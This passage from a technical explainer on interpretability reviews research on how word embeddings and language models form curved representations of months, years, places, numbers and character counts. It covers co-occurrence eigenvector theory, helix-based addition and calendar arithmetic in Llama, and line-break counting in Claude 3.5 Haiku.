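The constant eigenvector adds the same amount to every season, so it disappears when PCA subtracts the average vector. The equal pair of eigenvalues is then the largest. Scaling their two eigenvectors to length 1 and multiplying by √0.9 puts spring at (0.67, 0), summer at (0, 0.67), autumn at (−0.67, 0) and winter at (0, −0.67), which is a circle in calendar order. The remaining eigenvector adds a third coordinate, 0.27 for spring and autumn and −0.27 for summer and winter, which bends the circle into a saddle. Real embeddings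 of months also have this saddle shape, which researchers call a "Pringle", after the crisp.

The circle comes first because co-occurrence falls steadily with distance. Symmetry alone would not guarantee this. If opposite seasons had the value 0.4 and neighbours 0.1, the pair of one-cycle waves that forms the circle would have an eigenvalue of 0.6, and the two-cycle wave would have 1.2. The main pattern would then separate spring and autumn from summer and winter.

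Real months behave much like the example. In Wikipedia, they appear together less often as the interval between them grows, with a roughly exponential decline, and the predicted circle resembles both the word embeddings and the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) repeated the test on a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. A single value for each interval accounted for 87% of the variation among pairs of months. The predicted and actual month vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction.

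The simplest version of the theory also assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but about half of the Wikipedia matrix's eigenvalues are negative. Karkada and colleagues show that a weaker assumption is enough for waves to appear. Their predictions match the relative sizes of the waves but usually not their absolute scale.

### Years and places

The sequence of years doesn't wrap round, so its waves need not complete whole cycles. If co-occurrence falls with the interval Δ as exp(−Δ/σ), a wave of frequency k has the amplitude

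a = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k²))

which means that faster waves are smaller. The slowest wave runs from one extreme at the first year to the other at the last. The next one separates the middle of the period from both ends. Plotted against each other, these two trace an open arch. The faster waves add ripples in further dimensions, so a curve that looks smooth in two dimensions looks wavy in three. Wikipedia embeddings for 1700 to 2020 fit these predictions, apart from kinks at the two world wars. So many articles discuss those few years that the interval alone no longer determines how often two years appear together.

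Places vary in two dimensions and don't lie on a regular grid, so for the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues assumed an exponential decline with distance and computed the eigenvectors numerically. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the map, and so do the main components of the word embeddings and of Gemma's activations. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for months because the researchers chose the theory's parameters by eye instead of fitting them to the text. They also left out Gemma's strongest component because it mostly responded to two-token names, such as "New York".

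### Reading coordinates with a straight line

Gurnee and Tegmark made such maps well known with *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-2, an earlier family of Meta models, to predict the coordinates of 39,585 places and the year of death of 37,539 historical figures. On names the probes had not seen, R² was 0.88 to 0.91 for places and 0.79 to 0.84 for historical figures. They took this as evidence that the models had learned more than "superficial statistics".

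A linear probe can approximately recover the year or the latitude from a curved representation because a weighted sum of the embedding's wave-shaped coordinates can approximate a straight line. Karkada and colleagues prove that, with enough components r, the probe's squared error falls at least as fast as 1/r for a sequence and 1/√r for a map. Halving this bound therefore takes about twice as many components for years and four times as many for places.

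If the maps come from word statistics, plain word embeddings should contain them too. Researchers recovered the relative positions of cities from word statistics as early as 2009. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran Gurnee and Tegmark's test on static embeddings, representing each name by the average of its words' vectors. R² was 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Some of the words that track location are easy to interpret. Names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "organising", and names of western places are closer to the names of American universities.

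Llama-2 did much better, but mostly by placing names in the right country or century. Predicting each place's latitude as the average for its country is enough to reach an R² of 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was only 0.35 for Llama-2-7B and 0.06 for GloVe, a word-embedding method similar to word2vec. Barenholtz also tried embeddings that give each Wikipedia article its own vector, which removes the confusion between places with the same name. These reached an R² of 0.79, the same as the language model Pythia-2.8B, but their median error was about 2,450 km, compared with 760 km for Llama-2-7B.

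When a whole continent was missing from the probe's training data, every representation did worse on it than guessing the average position. The wave account gives a reason to expect this, because a sum of waves that approximates a straight line over some places can curve away from it elsewhere. Accurate decoding is therefore weak evidence for a map that goes beyond word associations. The comparison doesn't show whether Llama-2's extra precision comes from richer associations or from something else.

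### Distance along the curve

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) study what the distance between two activations means. They prove that if cosine similarity falls smoothly with the squared distance between nearby values of a concept, then the length of a path along the manifold is proportional to the distance in the concept.

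To test this, they linked each point to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest routes between points along these links. For calendar dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, the route lengths correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between dates. Colours fitted a wheel of hues less well. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century were in the right order, but recent years were too far apart.

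The fit became nearly perfect (0.99) when the researchers replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On this scale, the step from 1989 to 1999 is more than four times as long as the step from 1900 to 1910. The researchers tried the logarithm after the ordinary scale had failed, so the close fit doesn't confirm a prediction. The logarithmic scale also means that translation symmetry doesn't hold for GPT-2's years, since the same interval has different lengths at different dates.

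The exponential decline in co-occurrence also conflicts with the theorem's smoothness assumption if an embedding keeps every wave, because an exponential has a sharp peak at distance zero. Keeping only the slower waves rounds off the peak. Modell and colleagues did usually have to reduce the activations to a few dimensions before the distances matched.

### Removing the month pairs

The months still formed a circle in the right order after Karkada and colleagues removed the data on how often months appear near each other. They set M to 0 for every pair of months, as if months appeared together only by chance, and recomputed the embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The dot products between the months' new vectors came close to the deleted values. The researchers left "May" out when finding the plane of the circle, because "may" is also a verb.

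Other words carry the same information. "Ski" appears near "December" more than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. With the month pairs still at zero, embeddings built from just the twelve months and ten seasonal words recovered the circle. Using the number words "one" to "seventeen" instead, which aren't tied to a season, did not recover it.

The four seasons example shows why the circle is so robust. Suppose each season has 1,000 words that behave exactly like its name. The matrix now has 4,000 rows, and each original eigenvalue is 1,000 times as large, so the two that produce the circle are both 900. Setting the 16 entries for the season names to zero changes an eigenvalue by at most 1.9, which is far too little to disturb a pattern shared by 4,000 words. In general, the leading eigenvalues and the gaps between them grow with the number of seasonal words, while the effect of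 deleting 12 × 12 entries stays the same size.

This argument requires the vectors to have far fewer dimensions than there are words. With 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, the vectors mostly keep patterns that many words share. With 25,000 dimensions, they could also reproduce the deleted entries, and the circle could disappear.

The researchers edited a table of counts rather than training a language model on edited text. Deleting every sentence that names two months would be a harsher test, because it would also remove some of the links between months and seasonal words.

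### Analogies as parallelograms

In word embeddings, king − man + woman lands near queen, so the four words approximately form a parallelogram. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) and *Analogies Explained* (2019) derived conditions for this from pointwise mutual information. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025), Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues connect the parallelogram to the eigenvectors. They treat each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes and assume that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently.

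Independent effects multiply, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Take two attributes, royal (r) and female (f), each +1 or −1. Apart from a constant, the log co-occurrence of words i and j is

γ_r r_i r_j + γ_f f_i f_j

where each γ measures how strongly that attribute affects co-occurrence. This sum is the dot product of two vectors of the form (√γ_r r, √γ_f f). Leaving out the scale factors, king is (1, −1), man is (−1, −1), woman is (−1, 1) and queen is (1, 1). King − man + woman is then (1, 1), which is queen.

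Analogies also still hold after the word pairs that define them are removed. Korchinski and colleagues deleted co-occurrences such as king with queen from the Wikipedia matrix, and accuracy fell only slightly. The explanation is the same as for the months. With 20 binary attributes there are about a million possible words, and the eigenvalue for each attribute is of that order. Deleting all pairs that differ only in gender causes a disturbance on the order of a thousand, which is small by comparison.

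In real text, both seasons and attributes affect which words occur together. Karkada and colleagues show that if these effects are independent, the circle produced by seasons and the parallelograms produced by attributes lie in perpendicular subspaces and don't distort each other.

### Chords and stars

Moving every month forward by one is a symmetry of the calendar, and other families of words have other symmetries. Mathematicians call a complete set of such transformations a group. Storan and colleagues prove that if a group leaves the co-occurrence values of a family of words unchanged, it determines which wave-like functions the embeddings can contain, and the text determines only how strong each function is.

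They tested this on the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Transposing music moves every chord by the same interval, and inversion exchanges major and minor chords. A table of co-occurrence values with both symmetries accounted for 82% of the variation in the actual table. The theory predicts two interleaved circles, one of major chords and one of minor chords. The strongest wave in the text puts the chords on each circle in the order called the circle of fifths. The predicted and actual chord vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

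Storan and colleagues' other new example is less conclusive. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) found that language models represent 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. If how often two of these objects appear together in text depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the representation should also contain finer patterns, the spherical equivalent of higher-frequency waves. Storan and colleagues found these patterns in five of the seven models.

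The researchers also looked for the sphere in word counts from four stargazing guides and found a faint version of it. The cosine similarity with the true positions was 0.55, compared with 0.22 after shuffling the objects and 0.92 for activations from the language model Mistral Large 2. They had picked the four guides out of 24 astronomy books because the guides' word counts already tracked angles in the sky, which made a match more likely. The Wikipedia sample, with 130 times as much text, showed no such relationship. Simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much stargazing text would produce a sphere as clear as the model's. Co-occurrence is therefore a possible origin of the sphere, but the training data of these models could contain other sources, such as tables of coordinates.

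### When overlap between words helps

Co-occurrence also changes the usual account of superposition. In the toy models by Elhage and colleagues, features were mostly unrelated, so an overlap between two directions only caused errors. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, used features with realistic correlations. They divided Wikipedia text into chunks and recorded only which of 10,000 common words each chunk contained. An autoencoder had to compress this list of ones and zeros into m numbers and then rebuild it. Its output for word i is

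ReLU(‖w_i‖² f_i + Σ (w_i · w_j) f_j + b_i)

Here f_i is 1 if the chunk contains word i, w_i is that word's direction, and b_i is a learned constant. The sum over all other words is the interference, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. Interference from unrelated words is noise. But a chunk that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas", so a positive dot product between their directions helps the network rebuild "Christmas". If a chunk mentions every month, the months' contributions nearly cancel, and the network doesn't add "Christmas" by mistake.

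The network relies almost entirely on other words to reconstruct "Beatles". It could hardly reconstruct the word from a list that contained nothing else, but the other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the chunks that mentioned the band.

The bottleneck size m determines whether the network uses such overlaps. In a test with twelve artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle, the network arranged the features in a circle when m was below 6. From 6 to 10 it placed them in opposite pairs, and at 12 it gave each feature its own direction, perpendicular to the others. On real text, clusters of related words were distinct at m = 200 and weaker at m = 800. The circle of months also faded as m grew, followed by the ordering of Roman numerals.

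Adding weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, brought the clusters back at m = 800. If each of 10,000 words has its own direction of length 1, the squared weights add up to 10,000. If the network instead projects all the words onto 800 shared directions, the total is only 800. Language models usually train with weight decay too, so the penalty may also push them toward shared directions.

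Ordinary word embeddings keep the circle when given more dimensions, because their dot products have to match the co-occurrence values. The autoencoder only has to identify words, so with enough dimensions it can store each month separately. To predict text, a language model has to identify words and also use the relations between them, so neither system is an exact stand-in for one.

Prieto and colleagues also produced a map without any co-occurrence pattern. They trained a small network on questions such as whether Seattle is north-west of Denver, using each pair of cities only once. A linear probe trained on the embeddings of some cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98. Removing the probe's directions cut the network's accuracy from 98% to 22%, and keeping only those directions left it at 93%. The network had learned coordinates because the task required them.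 A map inside a language model could therefore reflect word statistics, the usefulness of coordinates for prediction, or both.

### From embeddings to language models

An embedding has one vector for both the month "May" and the verb "may", and the verb pulls that vector away from the circle of months. A language model can use the surrounding words to distinguish the two. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B only the names of the months, "May" stayed out of place in every layer. When they used prompts such as "The month of the year is May", it moved onto the circle over successive layers. The theory explains where the circle is but not how the model moves "May" onto it.

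Other research tries to extend the theory to models that predict the next token. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) describes one proposed link, in which contexts with similar next-token probabilities end up with similar representations. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that the average pattern of attention over a body of text correlates strongly with word co-occurrence, which could explain why co-occurrence influences activations in real models so much.

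The most direct test is to change the training text and train a language model again. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for numbers in *Convergent Evolution*. They trained transformers with 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text, edited differently for each model, and then trained linear probes to read a number's last digit from its embedding. A probe score of 0 means chance accuracy, and 100 means perfect accuracy.

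| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77.2 |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45.0 |
| Numbers exchanged with those of another sequence | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced by a random one | about 0 |

Limiting each training sequence to one number is the closest counterpart to removing the month pairs. A model trained this way had to learn about numbers from other words, because no two numbers appeared together, and it scored about half as high as the original. Exchanging the numbers between sequences preserved the order of neighbouring numbers but cut their connection to the surrounding text, and the score fell further.

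Both results suggest that surrounding words carry much of the information. But losing the number pairs did more damage than deleting the month pairs, so a trained language model may be less robust than the embeddings. The comparison is loose, since the number experiment measured last digits and the month experiment measured the shape of a circle.

Fu and colleagues also found that the embeddings contained patterns repeating every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in all versions, even the one with random numbers. How often each number appears in the text is enough to produce these patterns. Fu and colleagues suggest examining months and weekdays next.

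## Periodic codes for numbers, and how a model adds in calendar problems

Language models use patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers to add, and at least one model also uses them to answer calendar questions. When Llama-3.1-8B is asked "What month is six months after August?", it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Its representations of the months form a circle, but it doesn't find the answer by moving around it.

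### Storing a number as angles

A Fourier feature with period T represents the number n as a point on a circle:

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

The point moves like a clock hand that completes a turn every T numbers. At periods 2, 5 and 10, the number 14 has these positions:

| Period | Remainder | Angle | Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0° | (1, 0) |
| 5 | 4 | 288° | (0.31, −0.95) |
| 10 | 4 | 144° | (−0.81, 0.59) |

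The numbers 4 and 24 have the same positions because these periods capture only the last digit. Models also use periods of 20, 50 and 100, which separate such numbers. At period 100, 4 is at 14°, 14 is at 50° and 24 is at 86°.

In principle, the period-100 circle alone could distinguish every number from 0 to 99, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so a small error could turn 14 into 13 or 15. Neighbours are 36° apart on the period-10 circle and 180° apart on the period-2 circle.

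### Adding on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three open models add two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% of the 10,000 problems correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%.

GPT-J's activations for numbers had strong patterns at periods 2, 5 and 10, and a direction along which the numbers from 0 to 99 increased almost in a straight line. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. The researchers modelled the activation for n as a weighted sum of nine quantities: n itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They included 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. The pattern at period 2 was fragile, appearing when they analysed 360 numbers but not when they analysed 361. The interventions are therefore better evidence for these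 periods than the patterns are.

In the main intervention, the researchers gave GPT-J a problem with the first number changed, replaced the activation at that number's token with the helix's prediction for the original number, and measured how much the logit of the original answer rose. At the best layer, it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the original number's real activation, 6.13 for the first nine principal components and 3.09 for a nine-term polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit any arrangement of numbers. The circles without the line still raised the logit by 6.83, so they account for most of the helix's effect in addition. For whole-number division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, the helix did worse than the principal components, which suggests that it leaves out part of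 how the model represents numbers.

On a circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles. At period 10, 6 is at 216° and 8 is at 288°. Together they make 504°, or 144° after a full turn, which is the angle for 14. A network stores the coordinates of each point rather than its angle, but it can get the coordinates of the sum from identities such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

Earlier researchers found this method, the "Clock" algorithm, in small networks trained only on modular addition, where numbers wrap round after a fixed maximum. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J uses it as follows:

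1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token.
2. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum.
3. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into the answer.

At some layers, a nine-term helix for the sum reproduced the effect of the last token's activation better than 27 principal components did. GPT-J's mistakes also fit this account. More than 70% of its wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10, so the last digit was right.

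Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use circles because a line would have to be extremely precise. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number activations with an R² of 0.997, yet adding positions along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time.

They could not find the multiplications the identity requires. The helix for the sum also fitted Llama-3.1-8B less well than the other two models, so they think Llama probably uses a modified method.

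### Why different models use the same periods

Number frequencies alone can produce the patterns with periods 2, 5 and 10. Fu and colleagues found these patterns in every trained language model and word embedding they examined, including GPT-2, DeepSeek-V3 and GloVe. They compare this similarity across models to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species develop similar traits under similar pressures.

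But a strong periodic pattern doesn't guarantee that a model has a usable code for the last digit. The researchers trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same text. The LSTM had the stronger pattern at period 10, but linear probes for the last digit did no better than chance on its embeddings. On the transformer's embeddings, they scored 85 out of 100.

Even and odd numbers on a line can show the same effect. Suppose a model puts every even number at 0 and every odd number at 1, so that a single threshold separates the two groups. Now suppose it puts 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 at positions 0, 1, 3, 4, 6 and 7. The odd numbers are still 1 higher than the even numbers on average, so the period-2 pattern is equally strong. But the groups now alternate along the line, and no single threshold separates them. In the LSTM, differences among numbers with the same last digit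 similarly obscure the differences between digits.

The architecture and the training method both affect the number code. Adding residual connections to the LSTM, so that layers add to a running vector as they do in a transformer, made the last digit readable. Changing the transformer's optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, raised its score from 72 to 85. No model had a good code for remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9, so a model trained on ordinary text has no ready-made number code with a period of 7 to use for weekdays.

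Models can also learn periodic codes from arithmetic alone. Fu and colleagues trained transformers to add numbers of up to nine digits. The tokenizer split each number into groups of three digits, so each group in the answer was the last three digits of the sum of the matching groups plus any carry. This favours periods that divide 1,000, and all the models learned the last digit almost perfectly. When each number and its sum fitted into one token, the task didn't require remainders, and the code varied between training runs. When the numbers were in base 15, the models learned remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 instead.

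### Llama's answers to calendar questions

Feucht and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1-8B answers calendar questions by rotating around a circle of months, weekdays or hours. When the amount to add was at most one full cycle, the model answered 82% of questions about months correctly, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours on a 24-hour clock.

Most errors came from questions where the answer passes the end of the cycle. When adding up to 24 months, the model answered every question correctly if the answer fell in the same calendar year, but only 55% of the rest. If the model rotated around a circle, four months after November should be no harder than four months after January, so these errors are a reason to doubt that it does. The model also did badly on explicit modular arithmetic with moduli 7, 12 and 24.

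To find where the model combines its inputs, the researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS) at the last token. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting month gave the predicted answer 93% of the time, and swapping the number of months to add gave it 98% of the time. After that MLP, swapping the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, but the researchers could now swap the answer itself, with 85% success. Weekdays, hours and plain sums such as "6+8=" followed the same pattern at the same layer, although the two inputs of a plain sum were harder to separate.

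The researchers then looked for circles, using the method Engels and colleagues had used for weekdays and months. They found a circle for the starting point at the starting point's token throughout the layers. At the last token, they found no reliable circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined the inputs.

### Moving sums in and out of calendar questions

If the model answers month questions with ordinary addition, inserting the sum from an arithmetic problem into a month question should make it answer with the corresponding month. The researchers copied the activations in the subspace that holds the sum at layer 18 from "6+8=" into questions about months, expecting the answer February. Such patches gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, the success rate was about the same as the model's accuracy on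 comparable questions without a patch.

The reverse patch tests the rotation hypothesis more directly. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, so if the model had added on a twelve-month circle, they would have the same representation at this point. But when the researchers copied the subspace from each question into an arithmetic problem, the model answered 3 for the first and 15 for the second.

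Across the months prompts, including ones the model had answered wrongly, these patches recovered the correct sum 63% of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct. The model can get the sum right but the month wrong, as when it computes 30 for "twenty months after October" and then fails to convert it to June. The answers that were 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14, may occur because calendar questions never require the model to represent the hundreds digit.

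### Steering the calendar with number probes

Feucht and colleagues also trained linear probes on plain sums to read the sine and cosine at each period, then used the same directions to steer calendar answers. The sum for "four months after March" is 7. If they change the angles to those for 6, the model should answer June. For a target n′, the new position at period T is

α · r · (cos(2πn′/T), sin(2πn′/T))

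where r is the original distance from the circle's centre and α is the strength of the intervention.

Averaged over all prompts, this steering moved the answers to the intended months, weekdays and hours. But the researchers used α = 10, which puts the point ten times as far from the centre as it was originally. They say the need for such a strong intervention suggests that these features alone may not fully override later computation. Results also varied by prompt, with steering mostly failing for "three months after January" but working for most targets with "seven months after January". The patches are stronger evidence because they used values copied from real runs.

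### Twenty-eight shared neurons

To find the neurons that compute the sum, the researchers searched layer 18 for neurons whose output lies largely in the subspace that holds the answer to a plain sum. With a cutoff chosen by eye, they found 28, about 0.2% of the layer's MLP neurons. All the neurons that passed the same cutoff for months, weekdays and hours were among these 28, except for one hours neuron.

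| Task | Unmodified model | Only the 28 neurons kept | The 28 neurons set to zero | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Plain sums | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

The calendar rows cover amounts of up to one cycle. The interventions in the middle columns change only the MLP in layer 18. Accuracy stays well above chance without the 28 neurons, so other parts of the model must contribute to the answer.

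The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron's activity rises and falls with its group's period, and its output is an arrow on the circle for that period. Added together, the arrows in a group point at the angle of the sum, much as neurons in the motor cortex jointly encode a direction of movement. Removing only the two neurons with period 2 moved some of the probability from the correct month to the months on either side.

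In Llama's gated MLPs, each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by the other. For 17 of the 28 neurons in the hours task, one sum depended mainly on the starting time and the other mainly on the number of hours to add. The identity for cos(α + β) requires products of this kind. Gating may therefore give Llama a direct way to do the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find in GPT-J, which has no gates.

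The results for weekdays are the least tidy. In the patching experiments, the model seemed to count Monday as 5 instead of 1. Steering gave the most consistent results when Saturday was counted as 0. These may be the same numbering, because if Monday is 5, Saturday is 10, which has the same position as 0 at periods 2, 5 and 10. Feucht and colleagues do not claim to understand how the model numbers the days. They also leave open how it converts 14 to February, and whether other models use the same method.

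### What remains of the weekday circle

Engels and colleagues concluded that models use the weekday and month circles to do modular addition. Their experiments and those of Feucht and colleagues changed different parts of the process.

| | Engels and colleagues | Feucht and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Token | The starting day or month | Mainly the last token |
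| Layers | Early layers, with the effect fading at 15 to 17 | Mainly layer 18 |
| Main intervention | Set the starting point's position on its circle | Moved sums between calendar and arithmetic prompts |

Suppose the question is "Two days from Monday is", and a researcher moves the starting point on the circle to Thursday. The model will answer Saturday whether it rotates two steps around the circle or converts Thursday to a number, adds 2 and converts the sum back to a day. The experiments by Engels and colleagues therefore show that later layers read the starting day from the circle, but they don't show which method the model uses. The patches that separate 3 from 15 can distinguish between the two methods.

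The evidence suggests that Llama-3.1-8B converts the month to a number. The starting month lies on a circle, the model adds using base-10 codes, and a circle for the answer forms afterwards. Wurgaft and colleagues steered this kind of answer circle at layer 28. Converting a day to a number requires only seven distinguishable states, which is consistent with the finding in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the points between the days carry little meaning.

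Mistral 7B could still add by rotation, since none of these studies ran the arithmetic patches on it. Feucht and colleagues also did not remove the circle at the starting month's token. The model may well get the number 8 for August from that circle, even though it uses other circles for the addition itself.

### When the model has to work out the interval

The questions so far state how much to add. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, used prompts where the model has to infer the amount. In one, a conference runs from January 13 to March 13, and the model has to give the month when an equally long period starting on May 13 ends. The answer is July. If the three months are A, B and C, the answer is D = C + (B − A), wrapping around at the end of the year.

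The researchers tried all 1,728 combinations of months in ten versions of the prompt with different names, dates and words for "conference". On prompts that didn't repeat a month, Llama-3.1-8B's most likely next token was correct 62.2% of the time, and the correct month was among its top three 85.4% of the time.

They then split each activation at the last token into a sum of parts:

- the average over all prompts
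- the separate effects of A, B and C
- the joint effects of each pair (AB, BC and CA)
- the joint effect of all three (ABC)

The AB part for January and March, for example, is the average activation over every possible C, minus the overall average and the separate effects of January and March. If an activation were 1 when A and B match and 0 otherwise, neither month would have a separate effect, and all the variation would be in the AB part.

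In the middle layers, the AB part depended mostly on the interval B − A. The BC and CA parts were also organised by their own intervals, although the task doesn't need those. Around layer 18, the ABC part became organised by the answer D.

Removing the AB part around layers 15 to 17 sharply reduced accuracy, as did removing the ABC part from layer 18 onwards. Removing BC or CA had almost no effect at any layer. Removing the AB part at layer 15 also kept the ABC part from taking its usual form at layer 18, so the model builds the answer from the inferred interval. Changing the interval in the AB part shifted the predicted month to match.

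The unused intervals probably come from how the model represents months in general. When Arora and colleagues only listed three months and asked for the second, the parts for pairs of months were still organised by interval, though these parts were small. They attribute this to months appearing together in text, in line with the theory of Karkada and colleagues. The ABC part was not organised by interval in this test.

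In the later layers, keeping only the overall average and the ABC part made the model more accurate than leaving it unmodified. The researchers suggest that the other parts may interfere with the answer. The shift from AB to ABC also appeared in the six other models they tested, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, and with weekdays and musical notes. In Gemma models, the shift happened over several layers.

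An interval from one calendar often worked in another. When the researchers removed the AB part from month questions and inserted the matching part from questions about clock times, the model regained much of the lost accuracy. This fits the shared addition mechanism that Feucht and colleagues found. In both studies, the answer emerges at layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B.

The score that Arora and colleagues used measures only whether prompts with the same answer have similar ABC parts, and it would be just as high if the twelve answers were in no particular order. Their result is therefore compatible with that of Feucht and colleagues, who found no circle for the answer at that layer. Arora and colleagues did not examine individual neurons or test for a base-10 sum, so it is unknown whether Llama uses the same 28 neurons when it has to infer the interval.

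## Counting characters to break lines in Claude 3.5 Haiku

To continue text with a fixed line width, a model needs a count of the characters already on the current line. The text never states this count, whereas the numbers to be added in arithmetic and calendar questions appear in the prompt or follow from it directly. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, builds the count and uses it to determine when to start a new line. Few other studies follow a curved representation from input to output.

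### A limit the model has to infer

Source code, old emails, scanned articles and court rulings often have a maximum line width, so a model predicts them better if it can tell where their lines end. People can see when a line is full, but a model receives only a sequence of integers, one per token, which don't indicate how many characters each token has. The model has to learn the length of each token, add up the lengths on the current line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

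The main example has a limit of 50 characters. Two finished lines of 49 and 47 characters come first, followed by an unfinished line of 42, "element with atomic number 13, also called". Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring this line to 51 characters, so Haiku should break the line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to 46. For the aluminum prompt, Haiku gave a newline a probability of 79%.

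The finished lines are consistent with any limit from 49 to 52 characters, and "aluminum" would fit if the limit were 51 or 52. Gurnee and colleagues did not determine how precisely Haiku infers the limit from earlier lines.

The other experiments used ordinary prose, stripped of its newlines and rewrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width.

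### Ten features and one curve

A linear probe on Haiku's activations after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. As with years and places, this doesn't mean that the counts lie on a straight line.

The researchers looked for individual features with a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but covers several layers at once. Ten of its 10 million features rose and fell smoothly with the character count. Each was active over a limited range of counts. Neighbouring ranges overlapped, and the ranges were wider at higher counts. At the word "called" in the aluminum prompt, two of the features were active, one covering counts of roughly 35 to 55 and the other roughly 45 to 65. Place cells in animal brains work similarly, each active in one part of the animal's surroundings.

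Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among these 150 averages. In the first three components, the averages form a curve that resembles a helix, and in the next three the curve twists in a more complicated way. When the researchers rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone, they got nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions. Only two or three features are active at a time, and the curve moves from one feature's direction to the next as their mixture changes.

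Individual activations are much noisier than the averages. Probes trained to predict the exact count from a single activation after layer 1 had a typical error of five characters, which is enough to get the aluminum prompt wrong. The representation becomes more precise over the next layers.

### Why the curve ripples

A straight line would be a poor way to store 150 counts. Neighbouring counts need a minimum gap to stay distinguishable despite noise, so the activation for 150 would have to be far longer than the one for 1. Transformers rescale activations before using them, which removes most differences in length. A line also makes counts hard to compare, because attention heads compare vectors with dot products, and on a line the dot product multiplies the two positions. A count of 60 would produce a larger dot product with a width of 50 than a count of 50 would.

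Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would use 150 dimensions. It would also make 42 as different from 43 as from 143, so a small counting error would be as harmful as a large one.

A better arrangement makes each count similar to its neighbours and unrelated to the rest. Reproducing that pattern exactly takes about as many dimensions as there are counts. With fewer dimensions, the best approximation keeps only the slowest waves, the same truncation that makes the curve of years ripple. Suppose the counts lie around a circle and the model has five dimensions, enough for a constant and the two slowest pairs of waves. If all five have equal strength, the similarity between two counts separated by an angle θ is

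(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

The similarity is 1 for a count with itself, 0 for counts 72° apart on the circle and −0.25 at about 104°, then rises to 0.2 on the opposite side. Gurnee and colleagues call this rebound "ringing" and found it in Haiku, where the vectors for two counts have negative similarity when the counts are moderately far apart and positive similarity when they are farther apart. The ripples are the repeated bends the curve needs to produce this pattern.

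The researchers describe rippled curves as optimal, but this depends on the pattern of similarity they assume the model needs. In a simulation, they placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracted to its nearest neighbours in the sequence and repelled by the others. These points also settled into a rippled curve.

Besides ripples, the next steps of the computation require a matrix that slides the curve along itself. Most curves from the simulation don't allow this, but a curve made of sine and cosine pairs does, because a matrix can rotate each pair. Haiku's curve is close to this type, since sines and cosines explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components.

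### Adding up the token lengths

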